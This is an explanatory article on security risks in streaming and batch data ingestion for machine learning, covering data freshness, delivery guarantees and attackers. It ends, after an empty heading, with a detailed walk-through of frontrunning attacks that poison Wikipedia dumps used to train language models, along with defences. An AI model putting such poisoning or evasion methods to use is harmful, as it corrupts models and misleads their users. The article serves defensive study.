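# Streaming and batch data ingestion: security risks for machine learning pipelines

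## Streams, micro-batches and periodic imports

Data ingestion brings data from outside sources into the systems that train a machine learning model or feed it while it runs. It is the first step of a machine learning pipeline, the chain of programs that turns raw records into a working model, so data accepted at this step can reach every later one. Ingestion usually takes one of three forms. Streaming ingestion takes in each record as it arrives. Micro-batch ingestion collects a small group of records, typically over a few seconds or minutes, and processes them together. A periodic import loads a large batch on a schedule, such as every hour, day or month.

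*Architectural Design Decisions for Data Ingestion in Big Data Architectures* (Huang, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) catalogues design decisions for data ingestion, drawn from 42 practitioner articles and discussed with five experts. In the catalogue, the choice of mode depends mostly on data volume and acceptable delay. Batches suit large volumes that can wait, streams suit data that must be usable at once, and micro-batches fall in between. The catalogue covers security mainly as access control, encryption and policy enforcement. The mode also affects security, because it determines how many records a check can examine together and how much time there is to notice a bad record before a model uses it.

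### One payment, three routes

A cardholder might report a payment made on 3 March as fraud on 22 March, and a delay of that length is ordinary. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a working system gets its labels, the verified answers ("fraud" or "genuine") from which a model learns. Investigators phone cardholders about a small number of suspicious payments each day and get those answers quickly. Every other payment waits until the cardholder disputes it or until enough time has passed (a month, in the paper's example) for the system to count it as genuine. Some records never get a label. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that when a model rejects a case, the rejection can prevent the outcome that would have shown whether the model was right.

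The payment follows the same path whichever mode the pipeline uses. A shop's terminal or website sends a record of the card, the merchant, the amount and the time. A broker, the server that stores incoming records in order and passes them to readers, appends the record to a log. In Apache Kafka, the common example, a reader's place in each log is a single number, the offset of the next record to read. When the fraud report arrives, a program joins it to the stored payment to make one labelled example. The example goes into storage, a training job reads it, and deployment applies the changed model to new payments.

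In a stream, a reader picks up the payment within milliseconds and stores it. Nineteen days later, the dispute arrives through the broker as a separate record, and the program looks up the payment and immediately emits the labelled example. If the pipeline uses online learning (continually updating a deployed model from arriving data), the model takes a small training step on that example right away.

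With one-minute micro-batches, the payment and the dispute each wait in the broker until the minute ends. The join then processes all of that minute's disputes together. Training can run after each batch, or the batches can accumulate in a table until a later job uses them.

In a nightly import, a job reads everything that the broker has collected since the previous night. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) details the steps that follow for a model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. A daily pipeline writes one slice of a table, and the arrival of that slice starts a retraining job. The job trains on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 records, and holds out the newest day for testing. It then saves the model as a numbered version that nobody can alter, and moves a pointer so that the live system loads the new version.

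| | Stream | One-minute micro-batch | Nightly import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline has the payment | 3 March, 14:02 | 3 March, 14:03 | 4 March, 01:00 |
| Dispute joined to the payment | 22 March, 10:00 | 22 March, 10:01 | 23 March, 01:00 |
| Deployed model reflects the fraud | 22 March, minutes later | 22 March, minutes later | 23 March, 03:00 |

The last row gives the data age, which is the time between an event and the moment a deployed model reflects it, assuming that training follows at once. The data age is about 18 days and 20 hours with the stream and 19 days and 13 hours with the nightly import. The stream saves only 17 hours out of nineteen and a half days because the cardholder's own delay is much longer than all the others. For a label that arrives in seconds, such as a click, the same 17 hours would be nearly all of the data age. Fraud is at the slow end, along with credit and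 medicine, where labels take days to months according to Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. Regulated institutions add a further delay because they test and validate a model by hand before they deploy it.

### Small batches inside the stream

The three modes are points on a range. Even a Kafka sender, at the "streaming" end, groups records when it can before sending them, with a limit of, say, 64 kilobytes or 10 milliseconds. Structured Streaming, the streaming part of the open-source data engine Apache Spark, is the clearest case of a stream built from batches. Shrigondekar, Peng and colleagues (2026), who work at Databricks, report in *A Decade of Apache Spark Structured Streaming* that the company's customers run over 8 million production jobs a week on it.

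Spark Structured Streaming treats an endless stream as a series of small, separate batches. It plans each batch, executes it and commits the result before starting the next. *Fault Tolerance for Stream Processing Engines* (2016), a survey with later additions, explains how this makes recovery possible. Before each batch, Spark writes down the range of offsets it is about to process, and after the batch it saves its running state, such as counts and partial sums. If a batch covers records 50,000 to 50,399 and a machine fails at record 50,210, Spark goes back to the last saved state and runs the whole range again.

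That only works if Spark can look up where the source's data currently ends and read the same records again. Kafka supports both. Google Pub/Sub, another messaging service, has no "last offset", so the Databricks engineers had to add advance fetching and their own handling of duplicates to support sources like it. Each batch also had to wait for the one before, so some workloads used less than 20% of the available computing capacity. Letting consecutive batches overlap raised throughput by up to three times.

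Planning and scheduling every batch also adds a minimum delay of about 100 milliseconds, according to Apache Spark's *Structured Streaming Programming Guide*. Databricks' *Breaking the Microbatch Barrier* (2026) describes the launch of Spark 4.1's Real-time Mode, in which long-running tasks pass each record on within milliseconds. This mode uses batches only to track progress, and by default the engine commits its position every five minutes. Databricks' *Real-time mode in Structured Streaming* recommends the mode for jobs like blocking a fraudulent payment, and micro-batches where a delay of seconds or minutes is acceptable.

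Real-time Mode does not yet support operations that depend on earlier records, such as running totals, joins between two streams or the removal of duplicates. Spark's developers plan to start adding them in version 4.3. This matters for security because, for now, a Spark pipeline that compares each incoming payment with the previous hour's payments must use micro-batches or keep a record of those payments in another system.

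The choice between batch, micro-batch and pure streaming matters for security because a program can inspect a whole batch before committing it, and the size of the batch determines what the program can see. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) repeats an observation by the Google engineer Tyler Akidau that the three are implementation details of the engine, which is fair as a remark about what a query computes but less fair for someone defending the pipeline. *Approaches to Fraud Detection on Credit Card Transactions Using Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2020) reports on SCARFF, an early fraud detector built on Kafka and Spark, whose industrial partner handled 2.4 transactions a second. At that rate, a one-minute batch holds about 144 payments and a nightly import about 207,000. Twenty forged payments from one merchant might stand out in the one-minute batch but not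 in the nightly import, or the other way round if the attacker spreads them over the day.

### Three clocks

"Real-time pipeline" can refer to at least three things: how often data arrives, how often the model changes, and how often the pipeline refreshes the inputs the model uses for its predictions. In practice, designers set these rates separately.

In the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, payments and investigators' answers arrive throughout the day, but the classifier usually retrains once, at the end of the day. Loading and model updates can also be weekly. Kafka stores its records on disk, so a program can connect once a week and load that week's records together. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes a weekly pipeline at Snap that updates existing models with the most recently completed experiments.

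Stored batches can also be fed to a model as a stream. For one of the tests in *When to Retrain* (2026), Dasari took about 21 million network traffic records stored in 28 daily files, built streams of 50,000 records from them, and fed the records one at a time to a learner that updated after each one. This was a simulation in which every label was available immediately, but the method doesn't need live data, and a team could do the same every morning with the previous day's file. Dasari also models the delay while a new model is trained and deployed, during which the old one stays in use.

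Many systems combine updates at different frequencies. Netflix's *GenPage* (2026) continues training the previous day's model each day on the latest day's data and a sample of older data, and runs a full training pass less often. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) combines daily full training, partial updates within the day and a real-time cache of user features. ByteDance's Monolith, a recommender that learns online from a stream, is closer to continuous updating.

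*Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which "features are fresh, but supervision is stale". The system predicts how long a viewer will watch a given streamer over the coming days. It fetches the inputs for each prediction live, but logs requests into daily batches and updates the model once a day. With a three-day target, the newest day with complete labels is always three days old.

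### The training path and the prediction path

The second and third clocks correspond to two ways a bad record can do harm. The Fraud Detection Handbook chapter *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* divides the design of a fraud detection system into a stage that builds a model from labelled past payments and a stage that applies it to new ones, and a bad record can enter at either stage.

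On the training path, the record becomes part of a labelled example and changes the model. Poisoning means adding or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. It takes effect only after the next model update and deployment, but can then affect every prediction the new model makes until someone replaces it.

On the prediction path, the record changes the model's inputs but not the model itself. Fraud models usually compare a payment with aggregated inputs, such as the cardholder's average spending or number of payments per day. If a card has ten past payments averaging 40 euros, a purchase of 600 euros is 15 times the average and looks suspicious. If a thief first makes five purchases of 120 euros, the average rises to about 67 euros, and the same 600-euro purchase is only 9 times the average.

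How fast the trick works depends on how often the bank refreshes its aggregated inputs. Banks often compute these offline because they require heavy computation. If the refresh is nightly, the thief has to wait a day for the five purchases to count. But the same delay prevents the bank's model from detecting a burst of five purchases within the hour.

An attacker can also leave the stored history alone and make the payment itself look ordinary, which researchers call evasion. Solozobov treats evasion and poisoning as separate problems for monitoring. Evasion can leave the overall statistics of the inputs unchanged, so monitoring those statistics would not reveal the attack. Poisoning changes what the model learns and makes checks against labels unreliable when the labels arrive late. The five small purchases in the example could do both kinds of harm, because if the cardholder overlooks them,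 they enter the training data a month later as genuine payments.

### Event time, watermarks and delivery guarantees

Every record has at least two times. Event time is when something happened according to the record, and processing time is when the pipeline handled it. A payment made at 14:02 on a ferry without a connection might reach the bank at 20:30. Begoli, Hyde and colleagues (2019) stress in *One SQL to Rule Them All* that the two times are independent, so an hour of processing can cover any amount of event time. The pipeline reads processing time from its own clock, but event time comes from whoever or whatever created the record, and an attacker can use this difference.

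A pipeline that counts payments per hour needs a rule for deciding when an hour is complete. Stream processors use a watermark, a running estimate of the event time up to which all data has arrived. It is a function from processing time to event time that never decreases. If its value at processing time *y* is *x*, the system assumes that every record still to come has an event time later than *x*. For example, if the watermark is at 14:05 when the wall clock shows 14:10, the pipeline can close its count for 14:00 to 14:05. The assumption can be false, as it is for the ferry payment. *Aion* (Esteves, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) calls a watermark "always a best guess". Records that arrive behind the watermark are late, and the system either drops them or reopens the finished result.

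Delivery guarantees describe how many times a message takes effect when machines fail. Apache Kafka's documentation defines three. With at-most-once delivery, messages may be lost but are never redelivered. With at-least-once delivery, messages are never lost but may be redelivered. With exactly-once delivery, each message takes effect once and only once.

The two weaker guarantees differ in whether the reader saves its position before or after processing the records. A reader that saves its position first will skip some records if it crashes before processing them, which is at most once. A reader that processes first will repeat some records if it crashes before saving its position, which is at least once, Kafka's default. For exactly once, the reader has to save its position and its results together, so that either both are saved or neither is. For the disputed payment, the fraud label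 can be missing from the training table under at most once, can appear twice under at least once, and appears once under exactly once.

Kafka's documentation warns that some claims of "exactly once" delivery are misleading. In Apache Spark, exactly-once processing protects the engine's internal counts, but a restart can still write the same record twice to an outside system. Spark's built-in output to Kafka provides at-least-once delivery, whichever mode the engine runs in. These guarantees also offer little protection against someone who deliberately resubmits data. Kafka can recognise its own resends because each sender has an identifier and numbers its messages, but if someone submits an old payment again as a new message, it gets a new number and is accepted. Catching it requires a separate check for duplicates.

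### Who can interfere, and what looks the same by accident

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who work together against machine learning pipelines, lists the people and firms involved in a pipeline, including data owners, data providers, trainers and clients. For ingestion, it is more useful to sort attackers by what they can access.

An ordinary user can only submit records through the normal input channel. In the card example, this user is a cardholder, a merchant or a thief with a stolen card. Their records are correctly formatted and pass any check on the sender's identity. Users still control what they buy, when and how often. They also control some of the labels, since a false dispute marks a genuine payment as fraud.

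A data supplier, such as a firm that sells merchant risk scores or assembles training sets, controls whole files at a time. In the survey's scheme, the data provider prepares both the training and test data, so a dishonest provider can poison a model and also manipulate the test that should have detected the poisoning. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracing where models and datasets come from, also includes the threat of a hub distributing a dataset whose signature does not match.

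An attacker who can write to the broker or to storage, whether an insider or someone with stolen credentials, bypasses any checks at the point of entry. Depending on their access, they can forge records under other senders' names, change labels after the join, or move a reader's saved position so that it skips records or reads old ones again.

Even the nominally weakest attacker, who can slow or block traffic but not read or forge it, can influence what the next model learns by holding back one region's fraud reports until after the nightly cut-off. *Atlas* excludes network-level denial of service from its scope, which is reasonable for a system that verifies origins, because every record in a delayed feed can be authentic.

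Most bad data does not come from attackers. Huang and colleagues list common ingestion faults, including partial loads, repeated loads, wrong formats, and changes at the source that break downstream programs. Esteves and colleagues trace late records to network congestion, failures, configuration errors and devices with poor connections. These problems are hard to distinguish from attacks when the data arrives.

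| What the pipeline sees | Deliberate cause | Accidental cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same payment twice | Someone replays a genuine record | The sender retries after a network error |
| Fraud reports hours late | Someone holds back the traffic | Congestion, or a device without a connection |
| Amounts a hundred times too high | Someone poisons the data | The source switches from euros to cents |
| A region missing from the file | Someone deletes or blocks its records | The export stops halfway |

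A check on arrival can therefore judge little more than the data itself. The cause of a problem matters later, when the operator must choose between fixing a program and revoking someone's access. It also affects how much damage to expect. An attacker will look for the few records that most affect the model, whereas a fault occurs regardless of that effect, though it can still hit one shop or country much harder than the rest.

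## Deciding how fresh the model must be

Faster model updates leave less time to catch bad records. That may be worth the risk if fresher data makes the model much better, but sometimes fresher data barely helps. A team can measure the benefit on stored data before it builds anything, and published measurements give a rough idea of what to expect.

### What makes up the data age

The data age is the sum of five parts:

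data age = arrival lag + hold time + wait for the next batch + training time + deployment time

The arrival lag is the time from an event until its complete record, including the label, reaches the pipeline. The hold time is a deliberate wait before the record is first used in training. Deployment includes any testing of the new model and copying it to the machines that make predictions.

Suppose someone clicks on an ad at 10:00. The pipeline takes ten minutes to match the click to the record of the ad being shown, and it holds every example for six hours.

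| Part | Nightly import | Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival lag | 10 min | 10 min |
| Hold time | 6 h | 6 h |
| Wait for the next batch | 8 h 50 min (until 01:00) | none |
| Training | 2 h | seconds |
| Deployment | 30 min | 1 min |
| **Data age** | **17 h 30 min** | **about 6 h 11 min** |

Without the hold, the stream's data age would drop to about 11 minutes. The nightly import's would stay at 17 hours 30 minutes, because the click would still have to wait until 01:00. If a click arrives at 20:00, its hold ends at 02:10, so it misses that night's import and waits almost another day. If clicks are spread evenly over the day, a six-hour hold adds six hours on average in both designs, but in the nightly import it delays only a quarter of the clicks, each by a full day.

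The largest part of the delay varies between real pipelines. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) reports how long people took to make a purchase or other "conversion" after first seeing an ad. In a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 54% of conversions came more than a day later, and 13% came more than eight days later. Streaming would shorten the total delay by at most about a day. For the paper's two private customers, the longest delay before a conversion was about 22 hours, so streaming could make a larger relative difference.

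Deployment time can limit how fresh a very large model is. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes more than 26 minutes. A team with that network can't send updates of that size every ten minutes, however quickly its data arrives.

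Testing a model before release takes time too. In *WeiPS*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2020) describe a system at the social network Weibo that updates the live model within seconds, and they point out that this schedule leaves no room for the usual evaluation before deployment. A streaming pipeline can therefore be faster partly because it skips that evaluation.

A model updated daily can still rely on data more than a day old. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) update an ad model every day, but data preparation, training and deployment leave a gap of one to two days between the newest training events and the model's predictions.

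### Monolith

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance's recommender learns from users' actions within minutes. One Kafka queue carries the actions, such as clicks, and another carries the features, which are the model's inputs. A program joins them using a key unique to each request and writes the resulting training examples to a third queue. A user may take days to buy something, so features that go unmatched for too long move from memory to disk.

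Online training reads the queue of examples directly. Batch training reads the same examples after another job has copied them to long-term storage. Engineers use batch training, for instance, when they change the model's design and need to retrain it on past data. Both share one ingestion path, so a bad record that gets through the join can reach both.

The training machines and the serving machines hold separate copies of the model. Each copy is usually several terabytes, so ByteDance sends only what has changed. Most of the model consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user, video or other item. Every minute, the training machines send the live model the few embeddings that have changed. An update of 100,000 embeddings, each with 1,024 numbers, is about 400 megabytes. The remaining weights, which all predictions share, change more slowly, and the system sends them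 once a day, when traffic is low, so this part of the live model can be a day behind.

ByteDance also backs up its training machines only once a day. If one of 1,000 machines fails every ten days, the model loses a day's feedback from about 15,000 of 15 million daily users each time. The team found that this caused almost no loss of quality.

To measure how much frequent updates helped, Liu and colleagues used seven days of Criteo's ad-click data. They trained a model on the first five days and split the last two into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces, for update intervals of about 5 hours, 1 hour and 30 minutes. For each piece, they copied the current weights to a serving model, scored its predictions on that piece, and only then trained the original model on it.

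The score was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one, so random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Update interval | AUC, online training | AUC, batch training | Gain in points | Share of the 30-minute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 | 65% |
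| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 | 100% |

Updating every five hours gave about two thirds of the gain. Going from one hour to 30 minutes raised the AUC by only 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible. Given these results, a team that also counts the risk of learning from bad data has good reason to choose an hour, or even five. The batch model seems to have stopped learning after the fifth day, so the test doesn't show how a model retrained every night would have done.

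ByteDance also compared online with batch training in a live test on one of its ads models. Online training improved AUC by 14.0% to 18.1% on each of seven days. The gain on the Criteo data, expressed the same way, is about 0.5%.

Some of this difference could come from how the percentages were calculated, because the paper gives neither the starting AUC nor the formula. If the percentages refer to the whole AUC, the batch model must have scored below about 85%, since AUC can't exceed 100%. Another common method counts only the part of the AUC above 50%, the score for random guessing. This would raise the Criteo gain to about 1.3%, which is still less than a tenth of the live gain.

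The age of the batch model probably matters more, and the paper doesn't give that either. Almost any fresh model would look good next to one last trained weeks earlier. If ByteDance had frozen the batch model at the start of the test, the gap should have widened over the week, but it was 14.4% on the first day and 15.2% on the last. Either ByteDance kept retraining the batch model or the model was already badly out of date. In a live test, the model also influences which ads people see, and therefore what it learns from next, an effect that a replay of old data can't reproduce.

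The Criteo result is the better guide for planning because most of its conditions are known. The live result suggests that some models can gain far more, but it gives no way to tell which ones.

### Newer measurements

LiveUpdate, the system Yu and colleagues developed with ByteDance, avoids most of the copying between machines. Each serving machine uses spare processor time to train, on the last ten minutes of user requests, a small correction to its embeddings. Once an hour, it takes a full update from the training machines.

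The baseline system sent all changed parameters to the live model every ten minutes. Compared with that baseline, AUC for a model with no updates was 0.19% lower on Avazu's ad data, 2.24% lower on Criteo's and 1.29% lower on ByteDance's. With LiveUpdate, AUC was 0.09%, 0.20% and 0.12% higher. LiveUpdate's lead began to shrink about 45 minutes after each full update, as errors built up in the local corrections, and recovered after the next one. Such small gains can still matter commercially. Yu and colleagues cite industry reports from ByteDance and Tencent in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%.

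The 2.24% loss is hard to reconcile with the Monolith test, where a model that went up to two days without updates was only 0.37 points worse on the same Criteo data. This is likely because Monolith's model had already learned from five days of data, while LiveUpdate's tests started from a copy saved on day one. A model trained on so little data improves with more data of any age, so the 2.24% figure probably overstates the value of freshness.

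*Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup at Meta that resembles Monolith's. One pipeline produces the training examples and streams them to production models, which learn from them within seconds. Every hour, the pipeline also saves the examples to tables, which engineers use to prepare new models and train experimental ones.

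In live tests on two platforms, Meta raised its main engagement metric by 0.14% and 0.22% by giving its models longer user histories, of about 10,000 and 16,000 past events instead of 4,000. These gains don't measure the value of streaming. Guo and colleagues call freshness a well-established driver of quality but don't measure its effect.

### When frequent updates do little or do harm

Most of these results concern ads and recommendations, where tastes and items change quickly, but shop sales are steadier. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that the best retraining interval for forecasts of a single value was three to four weeks on one public dataset and eight to ten weeks on another. For forecasts that also estimate uncertainty, it was about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. More frequent retraining cost more and didn't improve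 accuracy.

*FreshCast* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that forecast electricity use, traffic and weather. Retraining all the weights every day reduced the error by only 0.10%. Six methods that keep adjusting a model as new data arrives changed its error by −5.8% to +1.9%, so at least one made the forecasts worse.

An update can also help one group of predictions and hurt another. *EviRec* (2026) compared two copies of a model that recommends places to visit, one updated monthly and one frozen. The updates improved recommendations of new places in all eight months, by 3.8% on average. For places the model already knew, the updates helped in only six months, and in the worst month the updated model did 3.4% worse than the frozen one.

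One cause of harm is noise. *Trinity* (2026), which describes a recommender for new users with volatile behaviour, reports that some days' data made the live system worse. Its developers now accept a new version only if AUC improves and the predicted number of clicks stays about as close to the actual number as before. *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction* (2025) describes a less obvious cause. When a model trains only on the newest data, the embeddings of rarely seen items stay the same while the shared layers that use them change, so the embeddings no longer match the layers. The paper proposes mixing in older examples that contain those items.

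Training sooner can also mean training on wrong labels. If a purchase can follow a click by up to 30 days, a pipeline that waits 12 hours will record many eventual buyers as non-buyers. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measured the effect on about 16 million Criteo clicks. A model trained on the labels available after a short wait scored about 2 AUC points below one trained on the final labels, and the gap closed as the wait approached 30 days.

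That is more than five times the gain from 30-minute updates in the Monolith test, though the models in the two tests predicted different things (purchases and clicks). The dataset was also fixed, so a longer wait never made the model out of date. In a live system, quality would probably peak at a wait that is neither very short nor very long. Where labels mature slowly, a hold may not reduce quality, because the pipeline should be waiting for the labels anyway.

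### Fresh inputs or fresh weights

Fresh inputs let a model respond to recent events without retraining, and they produce several of the larger gains that companies credit to "real-time" systems.

*TransAct* (2023) describes a Pinterest ranking model that received each user's latest 100 actions in real time. Users saved 11% more of the recommended images than with a model that lacked this input, although Pinterest retrained the weights only twice a week. The model still needed retraining, because the gain shrank over the two weeks after Pinterest stopped.

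FreshCast never changes the forecaster's weights. It writes each new observation to a memory. When it makes a forecast, it searches the memory for similar past situations and uses them to correct the forecast. This cut the error by 12.5% on the forecaster that He and colleagues used to compare FreshCast with the six updating methods. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when they stopped adding new observations to the memory.

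The balance is less clear in advertising. Yandex's ad system stores a summary of each user's long history and combines it with the most recent events when a request arrives. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries five days out of date reduced the system's gain by 0.38 points, while a model six months out of date reduced it by 3.40. It concludes that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries.

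But five days is much shorter than six months. If the losses build up evenly, the loss is about 0.08 points a day from the old summaries and about 0.02 from the old model. The result supports regular but not daily retraining.

Ploshkin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the inputs fresh and letting only the weights age. Their new model's prediction error was 0.81% lower than the production system's. That advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day between the last training data and the predictions. At that rate it would disappear after about 16 days, but the test only covered gaps of up to four days.

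Inputs have an age of their own. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, studies running counts, such as a card's payments in the last ten minutes. The age of such a count is at most

ingestion lag + time between recalculations + scheduling delay

and at least the first and last of these. With a lag of 15 seconds and a recalculation every 10, the count is between 15 and 25 seconds old, plus any scheduling delay. If a decision can tolerate only 12 seconds, recalculating more often won't help, and the team has to reduce the lag itself.

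Real-time inputs also require a lot of computation. *PinnerFormer* (2022), also from Pinterest, found that summaries of users' interests worked better when recalculated daily than when calculated only once, and better still in real time. But its developers judged real-time calculation too computationally demanding for production, because some users take hundreds of actions a day.

Attackers can manipulate fresh inputs, as the thief who raises a card's average spending with five small purchases shows, but inputs are usually easier to repair than weights. Correcting a false average fixes the next prediction that uses it, while removing the influence of a false training example generally means going back to an earlier model or retraining. If fresh inputs provide most of the benefit, a team can refresh them quickly and update the weights slowly enough for someone to check the training data.

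### Testing update intervals on stored data

A team can choose an update interval by replaying past data in time order, varying how often the model updates, and finding where more frequent updates stop improving quality. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) sets up its retail tests this way, defining each interval as the number of new observations that must arrive before the next retraining. The intervals range from one observation to the length of the whole test, which means never retraining. A bank might try one hour, six hours, a day, a week, a month and never.

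At each step, the model should predict on the next stretch of data before training on that data, as in the Monolith test. All versions should start from the same well-trained model. Otherwise, a gain from more data can look like a gain from newer data, as probably happened with LiveUpdate on the Criteo dataset.

The replay must give the model only the data it would have had at the time of each prediction. Guo and colleagues warn that if events from after a prediction request get into a training example, the model scores well in tests but performs worse in use. They prevent this by cutting off each user's history at the time of the request. If records can arrive late, as the ferry payment did, a replay that sorts by event time would let the model use records that the bank didn't yet have. The team therefore needs to store arrival times as well as event times, including the arrival times of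 labels.

The replay should also include realistic training and deployment times and score predictions throughout each interval. In one simulation by Rajula, every prediction came immediately after the input had been recalculated, so a one-minute payment count was never too old to use. On a real pipeline with the same settings, it was too old 60% of the time. The simulation also gave 60% once Rajula randomised the timing. A nightly model tested only on the first hour after its release will look too good for the same reason.

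Fresh inputs and fresh weights should be tested separately. Four runs are enough to start with: both refreshed often, both refreshed rarely, only the inputs refreshed often, and only the weights refreshed often. If refreshing only the inputs often scores almost as well as refreshing both often, frequent training adds little.

The team can then plot quality against the update interval. On the Criteo data, quality rises steeply between no updates and updates every five hours, less steeply from there to hourly updates, and hardly at all with more frequent updates. It is worth repeating the replay over several periods and plotting important groups separately, such as new and established merchants, because an average can hide losses like those in EviRec. A difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs is no reason to update more often.

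Where the curve has no clear bend, the cost of an update can settle the matter. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), a different work from Dasari's, proves an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over *T* periods:

number of retrainings ≤ *T* − √(*α*/*L*)

Here *α* is the cost of one retraining, and *L* is the largest difference in performance, in any period, between models trained one period apart. Suppose a team could retrain daily for 30 days, and each retraining costs 400 times *L*. Since √400 is 20, at most 10 of the 30 retrainings can be worth their cost. The limit is loose. In one of the paper's tests, the best schedule had no retraining once *α* reached about 0.5, but the formula could rule out retraining only above 0.96.

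Any estimate of the resources needed for retraining should include energy and staff time as well as computing time. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that retraining frequency strongly affects energy use, and it recommends designs that need retraining less often. Someone may also have to review the data and test the model before each release, and that work grows with the number of updates.

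The team can use the same replay to measure the effect of a hold on new data, by keeping the update interval fixed and withholding the newest hour, day or week of data from training. In the test by Ploshkin and colleagues, each extra day of delay took 0.05 percentage points off a 0.81% improvement, so a one-day hold would lose about a sixteenth of the new model's advantage but give the team a day to find bad records.

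## Poisoned data in periodic imports

A daily or monthly import leaves time to inspect data before a model learns from it, but if the schedule is fixed, an attacker who knows it can change the source shortly before the import runs. The change only has to last until the import has copied it, and the copy keeps the bad data even after someone corrects the source.

Suppose a bank imports a public directory of merchants and their lines of business every night at 01:00. At 00:50 someone relabels a fraudulent shop as a pharmacy, and at 01:20 the directory's staff restore the entry. Anyone who looks up the shop in the morning sees the correct entry, but the bank's copy still lists it as a pharmacy.

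How long the error lasts depends on how the bank imports the directory. If the bank replaces its whole copy every night, the next import removes the false entry. If it adds each night's copy to a table and trains on the last 30 days, the false entry stays in the training data for 30 nights, unless the bank also corrects records it has already stored.

### Frontrunning Wikipedia's snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this attack frontrunning and estimates how much of Wikipedia it could poison. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site for bulk text and instead offers regular snapshots, known as dumps. Many language models have learned from these dumps. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so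 a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely get into a dump.

At the time of the study, the English Wikipedia dump started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day, so an attacker also had to know when it would reach a particular article. This was predictable because the dump went through articles in a fixed order at almost the same pace each time, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its progress live. Carlini and colleagues could predict the times for most articles to within about 30 minutes. The true times were uncertain by roughly another 30 minutes, so the researchers assume an attacker could get within an hour on average.

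To find out how long bad edits last, they identified reversals in 18 months of English edits from the edit comments and measured the time between each reversal and the previous edit. About 35% of reversals came after more than 30 minutes, and about 32% after more than an hour.

An edit fails if it comes after the process has copied the article, or if an editor reverts it before then. The estimate combines both risks:

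share poisoned = average over all articles of (1 if the edit is early enough, otherwise 0) × (probability that nobody reverts it in time)

When the timing is uncertain, Carlini and colleagues assume the worst case for the attacker. If the records show only that the process copied an article between 10:00 and 10:50, they count an edit at 10:10 as too late, even though the process may not have copied the article until 10:45. They count an edit at 9:50 as successful only if it is still there at 10:50. Under these assumptions, an attacker using the timing that worked best overall could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles.

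The same method gave between 0.95% and 25.3% for other languages, with a median of 8.2%. Of the 35 languages tested, 22 were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so their timing is easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues made no edits and calculated the 6.5% figure only from public records. Nobody has demonstrated an attack on that scale, and limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts would probably keep an attacker well below it. However, the calculation allows only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could repeat an edit after each reversal. The data on reversals also omits bad edits that nobody noticed, which need no careful timing.

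### Random order and a one-day hold

One defence is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't tell when a given article will be copied. According to the paper, a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average, so the chance that it is present when the article is copied is about 2.5/24, or roughly 10%. This gives the paper's figure of 89.5% of articles protected.

Random order leaves about 10% of articles exposed, which is about a threefold improvement on the 32% of bad edits that last more than an hour. The 32% is a fairer baseline than the 6.5% of articles the attack was estimated to reach without this defence, because the 6.5%, unlike the 10%, counts every doubtful case as a failure for the attacker.

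Even that is slightly generous. By the paper's figures, about 10% of bad edits last longer than a day. Those edits would be in place whenever the process reached the article, so they alone account for the whole 10%, and edits that last several hours add to it.

The other defence is for Wikimedia to hold each article for a time after copying it, then apply any reversals made in the meantime before releasing the dump. Extending the review time from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits reverted from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the dump. Only reversals by trusted editors should count, because an attacker could otherwise use reversals to delete good text. With a one-day hold, copying articles in random order would add little, because the remaining bad edits have already lasted a day.

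Waiting one more day barely affects the freshness of a monthly dump, but it would make the data from the bank's nightly import a full day older.

Both defences depend on somebody noticing the bad edit. The 90% refers to edits that editors eventually reverted, so the hold would remove a smaller share of all false edits. It would help least with rarely read articles and languages that have few editors.

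### Split-view poisoning

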